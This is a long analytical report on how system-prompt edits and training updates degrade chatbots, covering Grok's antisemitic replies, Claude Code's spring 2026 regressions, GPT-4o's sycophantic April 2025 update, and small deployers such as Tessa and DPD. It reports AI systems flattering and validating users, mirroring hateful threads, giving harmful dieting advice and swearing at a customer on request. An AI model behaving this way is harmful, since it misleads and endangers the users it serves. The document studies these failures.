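The percentages don't transfer directly to real prompts, where instructions usually conflict less strictly. A field name can't be in two styles at once, but in most conversations a reply can be both clear and faithful to the fare rules. Those two instructions conflict only when the rules don't cover the question.

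Models also differ in how they treat a conflict between the operator and the user. In the study by Laddha and colleagues, later lines usually overrode an operator's line at the start of the conversation in every Qwen model. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the operator's line usually prevailed, provided that the model acted on any of the instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar split among eight models: some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for some it made no difference which of the two an instruction came from. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activations already contained a signal of which instruction it would follow. By altering those activations, the researchers raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 per cent. They tested this on only one model and four conflicts over formatting and style, so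 nobody knows whether it would work for a conflict about safety. The result does suggest that the outcome depends on processes inside the model that the prompt's writer can't see.

### The three lines that xAI blamed

xAI said that three old lines that had returned to Grok's instructions caused its antisemitic replies on 8 July 2025. The company's statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), quotes the lines and lists several "undesired results". xAI attributes most of these results to the lines as a group and only one to a particular line.

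In the first line, xAI told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Like the prompts that favoured refusing, this line isn't limited to one subject and changes a general tendency, here the willingness to offend. It could plausibly have made offensive replies more likely on any topic. But none of the effects xAI listed is specifically about giving offence, so the company blamed the line without saying what it had contributed.

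The second line read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." This line helps Grok answer a joke with a joke and a question in Spanish with a reply in Spanish. But the people who post in a thread set its tone, so any of them could, in effect, write part of Grok's instructions. xAI reported that the line made Grok put consistency with earlier posts ahead of responding responsibly or refusing, and that Grok reinforced leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech. If Grok was also shown its own earlier replies, one bad reply would have set the tone for the next, though xAI did not report this happening.

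The third line was an instruction to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat information already in the post. It best matches one effect on xAI's list, that Grok set aside its "core values" in some circumstances to make a reply engaging. The ban on repetition may also have mattered, because a bot that has to match the tone of a hateful post without restating it has to add something new in the same tone. That is conjecture, and xAI's statement does not discuss it.

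The strongest evidence for the mirroring mechanism is that assistants don't ordinarily mirror users on Nazism. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers had simulated users ask six assistants, including Grok, about the subject. Some of these users said that history judges the Nazis too harshly, and others were neutral. Each assistant's average score differed between the two groups by at most 0.27, on a scale where the researchers had set 10 as the right answer. Grok's answers to the sympathisers scored 10 at every turn. So a user's sympathies alone do not produce praise for Hitler, and something else contributed to it in July 2025. But the experiment took place about a year after the incident and used direct questions, with no thread of hostile posts to imitate. Testing xAI's claim would require repeating the experiment with the line about tone added to the prompt.

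xAI evidently believed its own account. On 12 July it added the line "You never parrot the crap from context" to the prompt for the bot on X, according to the record of changes in *Who Controls the Conversation?* The remedy is as broad as the line that caused the trouble, because the context of a reply also includes the posts and pages that Grok needs in order to answer well.

Some evidence suggests that the three lines were not the whole cause. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a thread from the weekend before a code update restored them. A user asked what might spoil films for some viewers, and Grok's reply included complaints about "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity" in Hollywood. When the user asked whether a particular group was responsible, Grok named Jewish executives. NBC News had found that an earlier Grok reply on the same topic criticised "antisemitic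 myths".

If the dates are right, the old lines can't have produced those replies. A likely cause is the prompt that xAI published that weekend, which included instructions about biased media and politically incorrect claims. If so, lines that don't mention cinema clearly changed an answer about films. But the user's second question was leading, and MS NOW notes that Grok's answers vary and that xAI may have made other, private changes. These replies were also much less extreme than praise for Hitler. Most plausibly, the published prompt had already shifted Grok's answers, and the old lines then made them much worse.

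### Ablation and interactions between lines

xAI named its three lines after what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". Because answers vary from run to run, whoever runs an ablation has to try each version of the prompt several times on the same inputs.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example. The prompt asked how long a jigsaw puzzle would take and had three parts: the puzzle's size and the workers' speed, a requirement to convert the units of the final answer, and an instruction to report a smaller number than the one calculated. The researchers removed each part in turn and collected five answers.

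| Part removed | Five answers | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Size and speed | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| Unit conversion | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| "Report a smaller number" | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The researchers attribute the 30 in the middle row to the instruction to report a smaller number, which the model followed once the unit conversion was gone. The last row alone would suggest that this instruction does nothing. The 30 is only one answer out of five, but it illustrates how a line's effect can depend on which other lines are present.

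Statisticians call this an interaction, and an operator can measure it with four versions of the prompt. If S is the score on an evaluation, the interaction between lines a and b is

S(both) − S(a only) − S(b only) + S(neither).

Suppose that Larkfield's prompt scores 80 with neither line, 80 with line a alone, 79.5 with line b alone and 77 with both. If the effects added up, adding both lines would lower the score by only half a point, to 79.5. The interaction is the difference between the actual score and that one, 77 − 80 − 79.5 + 80 = −2.5. Two colleagues who each tested their own line against the old prompt would both have seen a harmless change, and the damage would appear only after they had released both.

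Removing one line at a time from the finished prompt would catch this, because removing either line brings the score back to 79.5 or better. It would also make both lines look harmful when neither is harmful alone. The method fails when two lines do the same damage. Suppose the score is 80 with neither line and 77 with a, with b or with both. Removing only a or only b leaves the score at 77, so both lines look harmless, although removing both would gain three points.

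Testing every combination of lines is impractical for a long prompt. A prompt of 40 lines needs 40 single removals, but it contains 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2) and 9,880 groups of three. An operator who has just added one line can test only the 39 pairs that include it, since the other pairs aren't new. Even then, measuring an interaction takes more runs than measuring a simple before-and-after difference, because an interaction combines the random errors of up to four scores. In practice, staff have to guess which lines might affect each other, for instance because both concern length or tone.

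Most published ablations remove only one part of a prompt at a time. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) reports that, across five datasets, removing the description of the model's role lowered the score by an average of 0.029 and removing the required format lowered it by 0.035. *PRIME* (2026) removes four parts of a prompt for reasoning problems one at a time, and concludes that the prompt works through a "synergistic combination" of its parts. Single removals can't establish synergy, because they don't test the prompt with two parts missing together.

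Companies' published reports have the same gap. Anthropic named a limit on reply length as one of three separate causes of Claude Code's decline in spring 2026, and wrote that the limit hurt code quality "in combination with other prompt changes". The post-mortem describes an interaction but does not give the four scores that would measure it. Without xAI's ablation results, outsiders also can't tell whether its three lines each did harm alone or only together.

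### The same line on another model

The tests in PRIME that removed one part of the prompt at a time show more about how models differ. Removing the procedure for checking the answer lowered accuracy by 24.9 percentage points on a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), by 15.7 points on one with 30 billion and by 8.1 points on one with 120 billion. Removing each of the other three parts also hurt larger models less, so a line that a small model depends on heavily may be nearly redundant in a large one.

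So a company can't rely on old test results after it replaces the model underneath its chatbot, because the same prompt may affect the new model differently. Anthropic's engineers write that each model "behaves slightly differently", so they adjust Claude Code before each new release. After the April failure, Anthropic added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads, to ensure that a change meant for one model applies only to that model.

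### Are newer models less sensitive?

Much of the early alarm about prompts came from changes that did not alter their meaning. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts and found performance differences of up to 76 points on some tasks, according to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025). If that were still typical, editors would have to worry about every change in punctuation.

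Later work suggests that larger models are less sensitive to small prompt changes. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such changes to prompts for 50 open models and measured how much the contributions of different word combinations to the answer shifted. The shifts were smaller in larger models, in models further trained on example answers, and when the prompt included worked examples. A review of earlier studies in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) also reports that larger models are less affected by rewording. But Qin and colleagues found that a small change could disrupt these contributions even when the answer stayed the same, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the edit had no effect inside the model.

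Some papers still describe the problem as severe. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) says models are extremely sensitive to minor rewording, but the studies it cites for this are from 2024 or earlier. Part of the older effect may also have come from the scoring. Batorski and colleagues mention recent work arguing that rigid answer matching exaggerates sensitivity because it marks correct answers as wrong when they take an unexpected form. The experiment on Nazism had a similar problem. Many assistants answered "was it evil or not?" with a bare "Yes". When the researchers scored that word out of context, Grok's average for neutral users was 8.8. When they read it together with the question, the average was 10.

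Laddha and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with the newer, slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning switched on, the newer model was better at following a stated priority but depended more on the order of instructions when no priority was stated. When the prompt ranked the conflicting instructions, the older model obeyed the ranking in 74 per cent of cases and the newer one in 91 per cent. When two conflicting instructions appeared in one message without a ranking, the older model followed the first in 73 per cent of cases and the newer one in 86 per cent. With reasoning switched off, order affected both models about equally.

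Larger and better-trained models seem to react less to accidents of formatting and phrasing, although none of these studies follows the leading commercial models from one generation to the next. But companies train models to respond to what an instruction asks for, and they regard success at this as progress. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the system prompt had more influence on the larger of Google's Gemma 4 models. A more obedient model is less likely to be affected by a misplaced comma, but it will also carry out a badly conceived instruction more consistently.

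## Why did changes that passed testing still fail?

xAI has never shown that it tested the changes behind Grok's failures. Anthropic and OpenAI did test theirs, and both later explained how they had still released something worse than the version it replaced. Anthropic's account covers three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026. OpenAI's covers an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Companies have an interest in how they describe their own mistakes, but in both cases users and reporters supplied evidence that helps to check them.

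### A default that saved time

When Anthropic released its model Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set Claude Code's default reasoning effort to high. For some users, the model then thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The long reasoning also used up more of the usage allowance in their subscriptions.

In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, and the company accepted the loss in intelligence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the company's evaluations caught none of the three problems, which isn't quite right for this one. In early April Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, was still defending the choice on the forum Hacker News, where he posted as bcherny and called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic restored the high setting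 on 7 April, after users said they would rather start with more intelligence and turn the effort down for simple jobs.

A small average loss can be a large loss for some users. Suppose 90 of 100 test tasks are easy, and Claude solves them all at both high and medium effort. Of the ten hard tasks, it solves eight at high effort and five at medium. The overall score falls only from 98 to 95, but someone who uses Claude Code only for hard problems would have over a third fewer successes. Anthropic did not break its results down by difficulty, so this is only one possible reason why the test results looked better than what users reported.

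Anthropic announced the new default in a dialog box, and later added notices at startup and a more visible switch. Most users stayed on medium anyway. One of them wrote in reply to bcherny that he hadn't known about the change until output quality "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day's work as a result.

### A bug that needed an idle hour

Like Codex, Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model with each request. This includes the model's earlier reasoning, which gives Claude a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers keep recent conversations in a cache, a temporary store of text already processed. After a period without messages, a conversation drops out of the cache, and the servers have to process all of it again. InfoQ reports an extreme example from Cherny, in which a user who returned to a session of 900,000 tokens could use up a significant share of the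 usage limit with a single message.

Anthropic's engineers therefore decided that the harness would clear the old reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour, then carry on as before. Because of the bug, the harness cleared it again on every later turn and kept only the latest block. Claude could still see what it had done, but had less and less record of why. It repeated itself, forgot things and chose odd tools. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the harness treated this as a new turn, and Claude lost even its reasoning about the current step.

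Each deletion also made the request stop matching the cached copy, so the servers had to process the text again. The change was meant to save tokens, but Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reached their limits sooner than they expected.

The faulty code got past several human and automated reviews, tests of single components, tests of the whole program, and daily use by staff. To see the fault, a tester had to leave a session for over an hour (or simulate the gap), continue it for several turns, and notice that Claude had become forgetful. An evaluation that runs a task from start to finish would normally have no such gap. Forgetfulness is also hard to spot because it leads to poorer decisions, of a kind the model sometimes makes anyway, without producing an error message.

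Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", which surprised some people in the Hacker News discussion of its post. One wrote of leaving sessions for days before resuming them. Another usually starts a long task, does something else, and often comes back more than an hour later. A few comments can't establish how common this is, and Anthropic gave no figure, but the test suite evidently did not cover a habit that these users considered ordinary.

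The code reviewers had a different difficulty, because the bug arose from the interaction of three systems: the part of Claude Code that manages the conversation, the API, and extended thinking (the feature that lets the model reason at length before it answers). A reviewer who read only the changed lines might not have seen how the API would treat the same instruction when it arrived on every turn. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty change and the other code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not, so the wider context was not enough without a stronger model. Anthropic did not release Opus 4.7 until three weeks after the bug went live. This was also a single test, and the engineers already knew there was a bug to find. A reviewer that flagged every change would have caught it too, and Anthropic did not report how often its tool raises false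 alarms.

Two other things made the bug harder for staff to notice. Many of them used a version of Claude Code meant for trying out new features, which included a server-side message-queuing experiment that customers did not have. A separate change to how the program displays reasoning also happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tried the public version often saw nothing wrong. If the display change had reached customers, it would have suppressed the bug for many of them too, but Anthropic did not disclose how many sessions the bug affected.

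### The length limit

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, this makes it smarter on hard problems but also uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, the team added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final replies to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". The limit on text between tool calls had no such exception.

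Anthropic did not explain how the limit caused harm, but it may have done so by restricting what Claude writes between two tool calls, which becomes part of the text from which it computes its next step. In 25 words, Claude can note that a test fails because of a wrong time zone, but it can't also list two other possible causes and why it ruled them out. The prompt did not mention the model's separate reasoning, where Claude could presumably still work at length, so it is a little surprising that the effect was large enough for Anthropic to call it "outsized".

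The team tested the change for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating users' complaints, it ran more ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

Running the same evaluations for several weeks doesn't help if none of them contains the kind of task that suffers. Anthropic described the second set of evaluations only as "broader". A reader in the discussion of Anthropic's post asked what the second set contained that the first did not, but the post doesn't include that information. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, a member of that team, explained that its evaluations start from capability, meaning whether Claude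 fixes the bug and passes the tests when given all the code and a complete description of the task. A complete description leaves Claude with less to work out in writing, so the limit might do little harm on such tasks and more on long, loosely described ones. This is a guess that would be easy to check if Anthropic named the evaluation.

Staff may also have worked under the limit before customers did. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code in late March. According to a personal blog, *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis*, the company's internal builds already contained numeric length limits, which had cut the model's output by about 1.2 per cent. If the blog's unconfirmed claims are right, staff used the limit for at least two weeks, and no objection from them stopped it. That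 would be understandable, because one person can hardly notice a drop in success rate this small. Somebody who gives Claude 20 tasks a week and sees 16 succeed would have to notice that the average had slipped to about 15½.

Anthropic also did not specify whether the 3 per cent drop was three percentage points or 3 per cent of Claude's earlier score. If Claude solved 80 per cent of the tasks before the change, the two readings give similar results, 77 and 77.6 per cent. If it solved only 30 per cent, they give 27 and 29.1 per cent. A fall to 27 per cent would mean Claude had lost a tenth of the tasks it used to solve, while a fall to 29.1 per cent would mean it had lost about one in 33.

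Anthropic also did not give the number of tasks or runs. Suppose the evaluation had 500 tasks, Claude solved about 80 per cent of them, and each run was independent. Even if the limit had no effect, chance would produce a drop of three points or more in about 12 per cent of comparisons. Both models would drop that much only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the agreement between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is some evidence that the limit hurt performance. But if Anthropic ran ten such evaluations and reported the worst, the chance of at least one double drop would rise to about 13 per cent. The limit probably did hurt performance, since Anthropic removed it at once even though it saved tokens, but the published number is a poor guide to how much.

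Outside measurements don't isolate the effect of any of the three faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said Claude's code quality had fallen by 47 per cent. His team tracked defects, security issues and task completion rates, but the article doesn't give the dates, so readers can't tell which of the faults, if any, he was measuring. The article also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of coding tasks, compared with 51 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. Those figures compare two models, so they are almost no help in judging the effect of an edit.

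### Why three faults looked like one vague decline

Anthropic's dates show how the faults overlapped.

| Dates in 2026 | Fault in effect | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Users of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 on the default setting |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort and deleted reasoning | The same users, and people who resumed a session after an idle hour |
| 7–9 April | Deleted reasoning | People who resumed a session after an idle hour |
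| 10–15 April | None of the three | People who had not yet installed the repaired version |
| 16–19 April | Length limit | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

Two programmers in the same office could therefore disagree about whether anything was wrong. Raising the effort setting would have fixed the problem for most of March, but not for someone affected by the bug in April. Claude's API was unaffected throughout, so a benchmark run directly through it would have shown no decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but its staff found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and at first they couldn't reproduce the problems.

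The lower default also gave the company a ready explanation for complaints that had another cause. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set the effort to maximum and still found Claude "extremely sloppy". The lower default can't explain that, but the bug could. On Hacker News, another user told Cherny that Claude rushed to finish its work even on high effort. Cherny asked for a report so that the team could see whether there was a problem or whether the behaviour was "within variance". The request was reasonable, but by the time of the thread, about 6 April, the bug had been live for more than a week.

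The explanation also remained in use after Anthropic had fixed the fault. When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic pointed to a post from early March in which Cherny told users how to change the effort setting. By the time the article appeared on 16 April, the company had restored the old default nine days earlier and repaired the bug six days earlier, and it was releasing the length limit that same day. Nolan reports that some users felt "gaslit". The record fits confusion at least as well as deceit, because Anthropic's own staff had struggled to see the fault.

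The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to InfoQ, she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had started editing files before reading them and was reasoning less. Cherny objected that Anthropic had begun to hide the model's reasoning from users, so the stored files no longer contained it. This is a fair objection to her estimate of how much Claude reasoned, but it doesn't affect her evidence on editing habits, which comes from the tool calls.

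As Nolan describes Laurenzo's analysis, the shift ran from late February into early March, so it began before the first of Anthropic's three changes. Cherny mentioned an earlier change: since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had set its own thinking time by default. The post-mortem does not list this among the causes. It may have contributed, or Laurenzo's work may have changed in a way that altered the figures. Her analysis supports the complaint that Claude Code got worse, but the post-mortem may not list every reason.

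All three changes were meant to save time or tokens, which fed speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies that it ever degrades its models on purpose. Both can be true, because a team can look for savings in good faith and still misjudge them. It can measure the saved time and tokens on the first day, but slightly worse work spread over many users is harder to detect.

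### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's failure came from a training update that changed GPT-4o's weights, not from an edit to the system prompt. The case is still useful here because OpenAI described each stage of its review and a newspaper later investigated the decision to release the update.

The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

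OpenAI usually develops many small adjustments to training, tests each separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. This time the adjustments included better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

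An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that training scores each answer on honesty and on popularity with users. An honest answer about a bad business plan gets 8 for honesty and 5 for popularity. A flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If w is the weight on popularity, and 1 − w the weight on honesty, the totals are:

honest answer: 8(1 − w) + 5w

flattering answer: 6(1 − w) + 9w

The honest answer leads by 2 − 6w points. Suppose three separate changes each add 0.15 to w, starting from zero. With any one of them, the honest answer still leads by 1.1 points, and training continues to favour it. With all three, w is 0.45 and the flattering answer leads by 0.7 points. Testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed this reversal. The real changes were less uniform. For instance, OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did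 so in general.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from earlier the same week, had blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". The two accounts are compatible. A person who is told that a poor plan is brilliant may well click the thumbs-up and find out weeks later that the praise was worthless, but the rating records only the first reaction.

### What the reviewers saw

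The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users, and a version known internally as HH stood out.

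| Stage | What OpenAI examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | High enough for HH to reach the A/B test |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
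| Expert spot checks | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers found it slightly off |

None of the formal evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. A test for sycophancy was clearly feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The safety evaluations were unlikely to catch the problem because they mostly concerned people who want to misuse the model, while people harmed by sycophantic answers have usually asked innocent questions.

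OpenAI had already trained the model partly on users' approval, and the A/B test then measured that approval again. If people reward flattery, they will reward it at both stages, so the test was not an independent check on the training. Choosing between several versions makes this worse, because picking the most popular one tends to select the one that flatters most.

Four employees told the reporters that people in the test were also more likely to come back to HH every day. OpenAI's own account mentions "patterns of use" only in general terms and attributes the release to positive signals from users. By that spring, the return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. A spokesperson said the company tracks it because people come back to a product they find useful. But people also come back to a product that flatters them, and the return rate can't be used to tell which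 is happening.

### Did anyone warn of sycophancy by name?

OpenAI and the newspaper agree that some expert testers disliked the model and that the company released it anyway, but they differ on what the testers said. According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article places this before the release but gives no date.

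The accounts may describe the same conversations, since excessive praise is a matter of tone and a remark in a chat channel may not count as a formal flag. But overruling a team that had named the fault is harder to excuse than overruling a tester who only felt that something was off, especially since OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged that fault.

The newspaper's version is more specific and has several sources for the Slack channel. But those sources spoke months later, after the doubters had been proved right, and people tend to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. OpenAI wrote its account within a week of the rollback, but its reputation was at stake. Some employees probably discussed sycophancy by name before the release. We don't know how clearly they raised it with the people who made the decision.

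The rollback also showed that when a model drifts a little with each update, comparing each version with the last understates how far it has moved overall. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, and described its behaviour as "more balanced". Yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

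When it withdrew the update, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, three of whom died. Those cases do not measure the harm from HH, which was the standard version for only a few days. Several of the conversations in the article began before HH or continued for months with other versions.

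### The blind spots compared

| | Medium effort | Deleted reasoning | Length limit | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a test cover the harm? | Yes, but Anthropic accepted the loss | Apparently none with a long pause | Not in the first set | None for sycophancy |
| Which measures favoured the change? | Speed and token use | Expected savings, though the bug probably raised token use | Token use | Ratings and return visits |
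| Did other changes matter? | No sign of it | Two experiments hid the bug | Other prompt edits added to the harm | Several training changes combined |
| Who gave warning? | Users, after release | Users, after release | Users, after release | Expert testers, before release |

Catching the fault in GPT-4o required both a test for sycophancy and a model that contained all the changes. OpenAI tested the changes singly and also evaluated the combined model before releasing them together, but that evaluation looked good because it contained no test for sycophancy. In the invented example, testing each change alone for flattery would have found nothing alarming, because the honest answer still won each time.

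It is less clear why testing missed the harm from the length limit. Anthropic wrote that the limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, but did not explain whether the first weeks of testing covered the whole new prompt or only parts of it. The narrow set of evaluations was the main problem if staff tested the whole prompt, but if they tested the lines separately, they may also have made OpenAI's mistake. The bug was different because other changes made it harder to see but did not make it worse.

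Measures that improved because of the fault misled OpenAI more badly than Anthropic. Saving tokens is a legitimate aim, but it raises the obvious question of what is lost, which Anthropic checked with too few tests. User approval is more misleading because it looks like a measure of quality. OpenAI's testers doubted whether the approval number meant anything, yet to decision-makers that same number seemed to answer their doubts.

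Both companies promised broader tests and slower releases. More tests will help with faults that somebody has already thought of. Three months after the post-mortem, Wu said in the interview with Willison that her team still did not have "complete confidence" that a change to the system prompt improves the output. The team was adding tests for behaviour that annoys people, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. It ranks such problems by users' feedback and works down the list, so users will often be the first to encounter a new kind of fault.

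That makes early human warnings valuable, but it doesn't mean a company should always act on them. Expert testers may feel that most new versions are slightly off because they know the old one well, and some users complain about every update. OpenAI did not disclose how often its testers had voiced similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and Anthropic did not publish the normal rate of complaints about Claude Code. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the warnings stood out at the time or only in hindsight. OpenAI still had more reason to listen to its testers than Anthropic had to listen to Claude Code's users, because the testers' job was to judge the model's tone, they spoke before the release, and no other stage of the review had examined what worried them.

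## Are small teams more prone to these failures?

Anthropic and OpenAI had testers, reviewers and several stages of approval, and both still released changes that made their products worse. Most chatbots have far fewer safeguards. A company like Larkfield Air may leave its chatbot to two or three people who also run the rest of the website, and there are good reasons to expect such a team to make more mistakes.

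In a small team, the person who writes an edit often also approves and releases it, so everyone who reads the new sentence already knows what it was meant to say. The prompt may also have no owner, so marketing and customer service can each add a line without noticing that the two conflict. Small teams may have nothing to test an edit with, as Tafreshipour and colleagues found in most of the open-source projects whose old prompts they tried to re-run. If the founder asks for an edit, the employee who should send it back may depend on the founder for their job. And if a company rents its chatbot, the supplier may change it without asking.

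A small deployer also learns more slowly from its users. Suppose an edit spoils one conversation in 500. A service with a million conversations a day will have about 2,000 bad ones on the first day, and somebody will complain. Larkfield, with 50 conversations a day, would wait ten days on average for its first bad one, and the chance of having none in a week is 0.998³⁵⁰, or about 50 per cent. The fault affects fewer customers at a small deployer, but it can stay in place for months.

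### A supplier's upgrade

Something like this happened to Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. The clinical psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead the team that built it, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit. The version they tested could use only prewritten replies. Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, ran Tessa for NEDA at no charge. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass added an "enhanced question and answer feature" in a 2022 systems upgrade. The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could now write answers that no expert had read.

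In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent in her screenshots. Gizmodo reports that a psychologist who tried the bot got similar advice, but that outsiders can't tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 users did.

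NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA had approved the change. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that NEDA had not been consulted, according to Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that*. NEDA also told Cheddar that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". The contract would show what NEDA had agreed to, but it might not show whether anyone at NEDA had understood that "enhanced question and answer" meant new, unscripted replies.

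NEDA had also received a warning in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders association sent it screenshots in which Tessa recommended fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws attributed that answer to the prewritten script, though Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. He says NEDA also sent Cass a complaint in early 2023, this one about the generative feature. Thompson said she didn't know which complaint he meant. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA had seen the new behaviour before Maxwell did, perhaps without realising what caused it.

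NEDA could have kept a list of Tessa's prewritten replies, sent the chatbot the same 20 questions every month and looked for any answer that wasn't on the list. One employee could have done this without access to Cass's software. The case is therefore good evidence that a client needs its own tests, but weaker evidence about team size, because a large supplier can surprise its clients in the same way.

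### Was an edit to blame?

The parcel carrier DPD disabled part of its British chatbot in January 2024 after it swore at Ashley Beauchamp, a customer trying to trace a parcel. Beauchamp also got it to write a poem about how terrible the company was, and one post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD said that "an error occurred after a system update yesterday", according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. DPD did not specify in that statement whether the update had changed the prompt, the model or a filter.

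The update may not have been the whole cause. Beauchamp had asked the bot to "exaggerate and be over the top in your hatred", and even a chatbot unchanged for months may comply with such a request. A month earlier, a car dealership's bot had agreed to sell a Chevrolet for a dollar, and the BBC mentions no update there. DPD could have checked by sending Beauchamp's messages to the previous version several times. If that version regularly refused to swear, the update was at fault.

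DPD is also a poor example of a small deployer. It is a large company, and it said it had used AI in its chat successfully for a number of years. The size of the team that looked after the chatbot would matter more than the size of the company, but DPD's statement did not include it.

More recent cases are no easier to use as evidence. In January 2025 a chatbot at the British bank Virgin Money told off a customer for typing the word "virgin", apparently because it took the bank's name for an insult. Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reports that the bank apologised. The cause looks more like a crude word filter than a bad edit. In 2026 the AI agent of Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, rambled about its mother. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) explains that this kind of agent can also quote outdated prices if it is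 poorly connected to current data, which can happen without any edit. It is unclear whether a recent edit caused either incident, and neither company is small. Small teams' edits probably go wrong often, but newspapers seldom report them.

### A change that worked as intended

Replika is an app that offers AI companions, which many users treat as friends or partners. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The company tightened its age checks and also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide without telling them first, so companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

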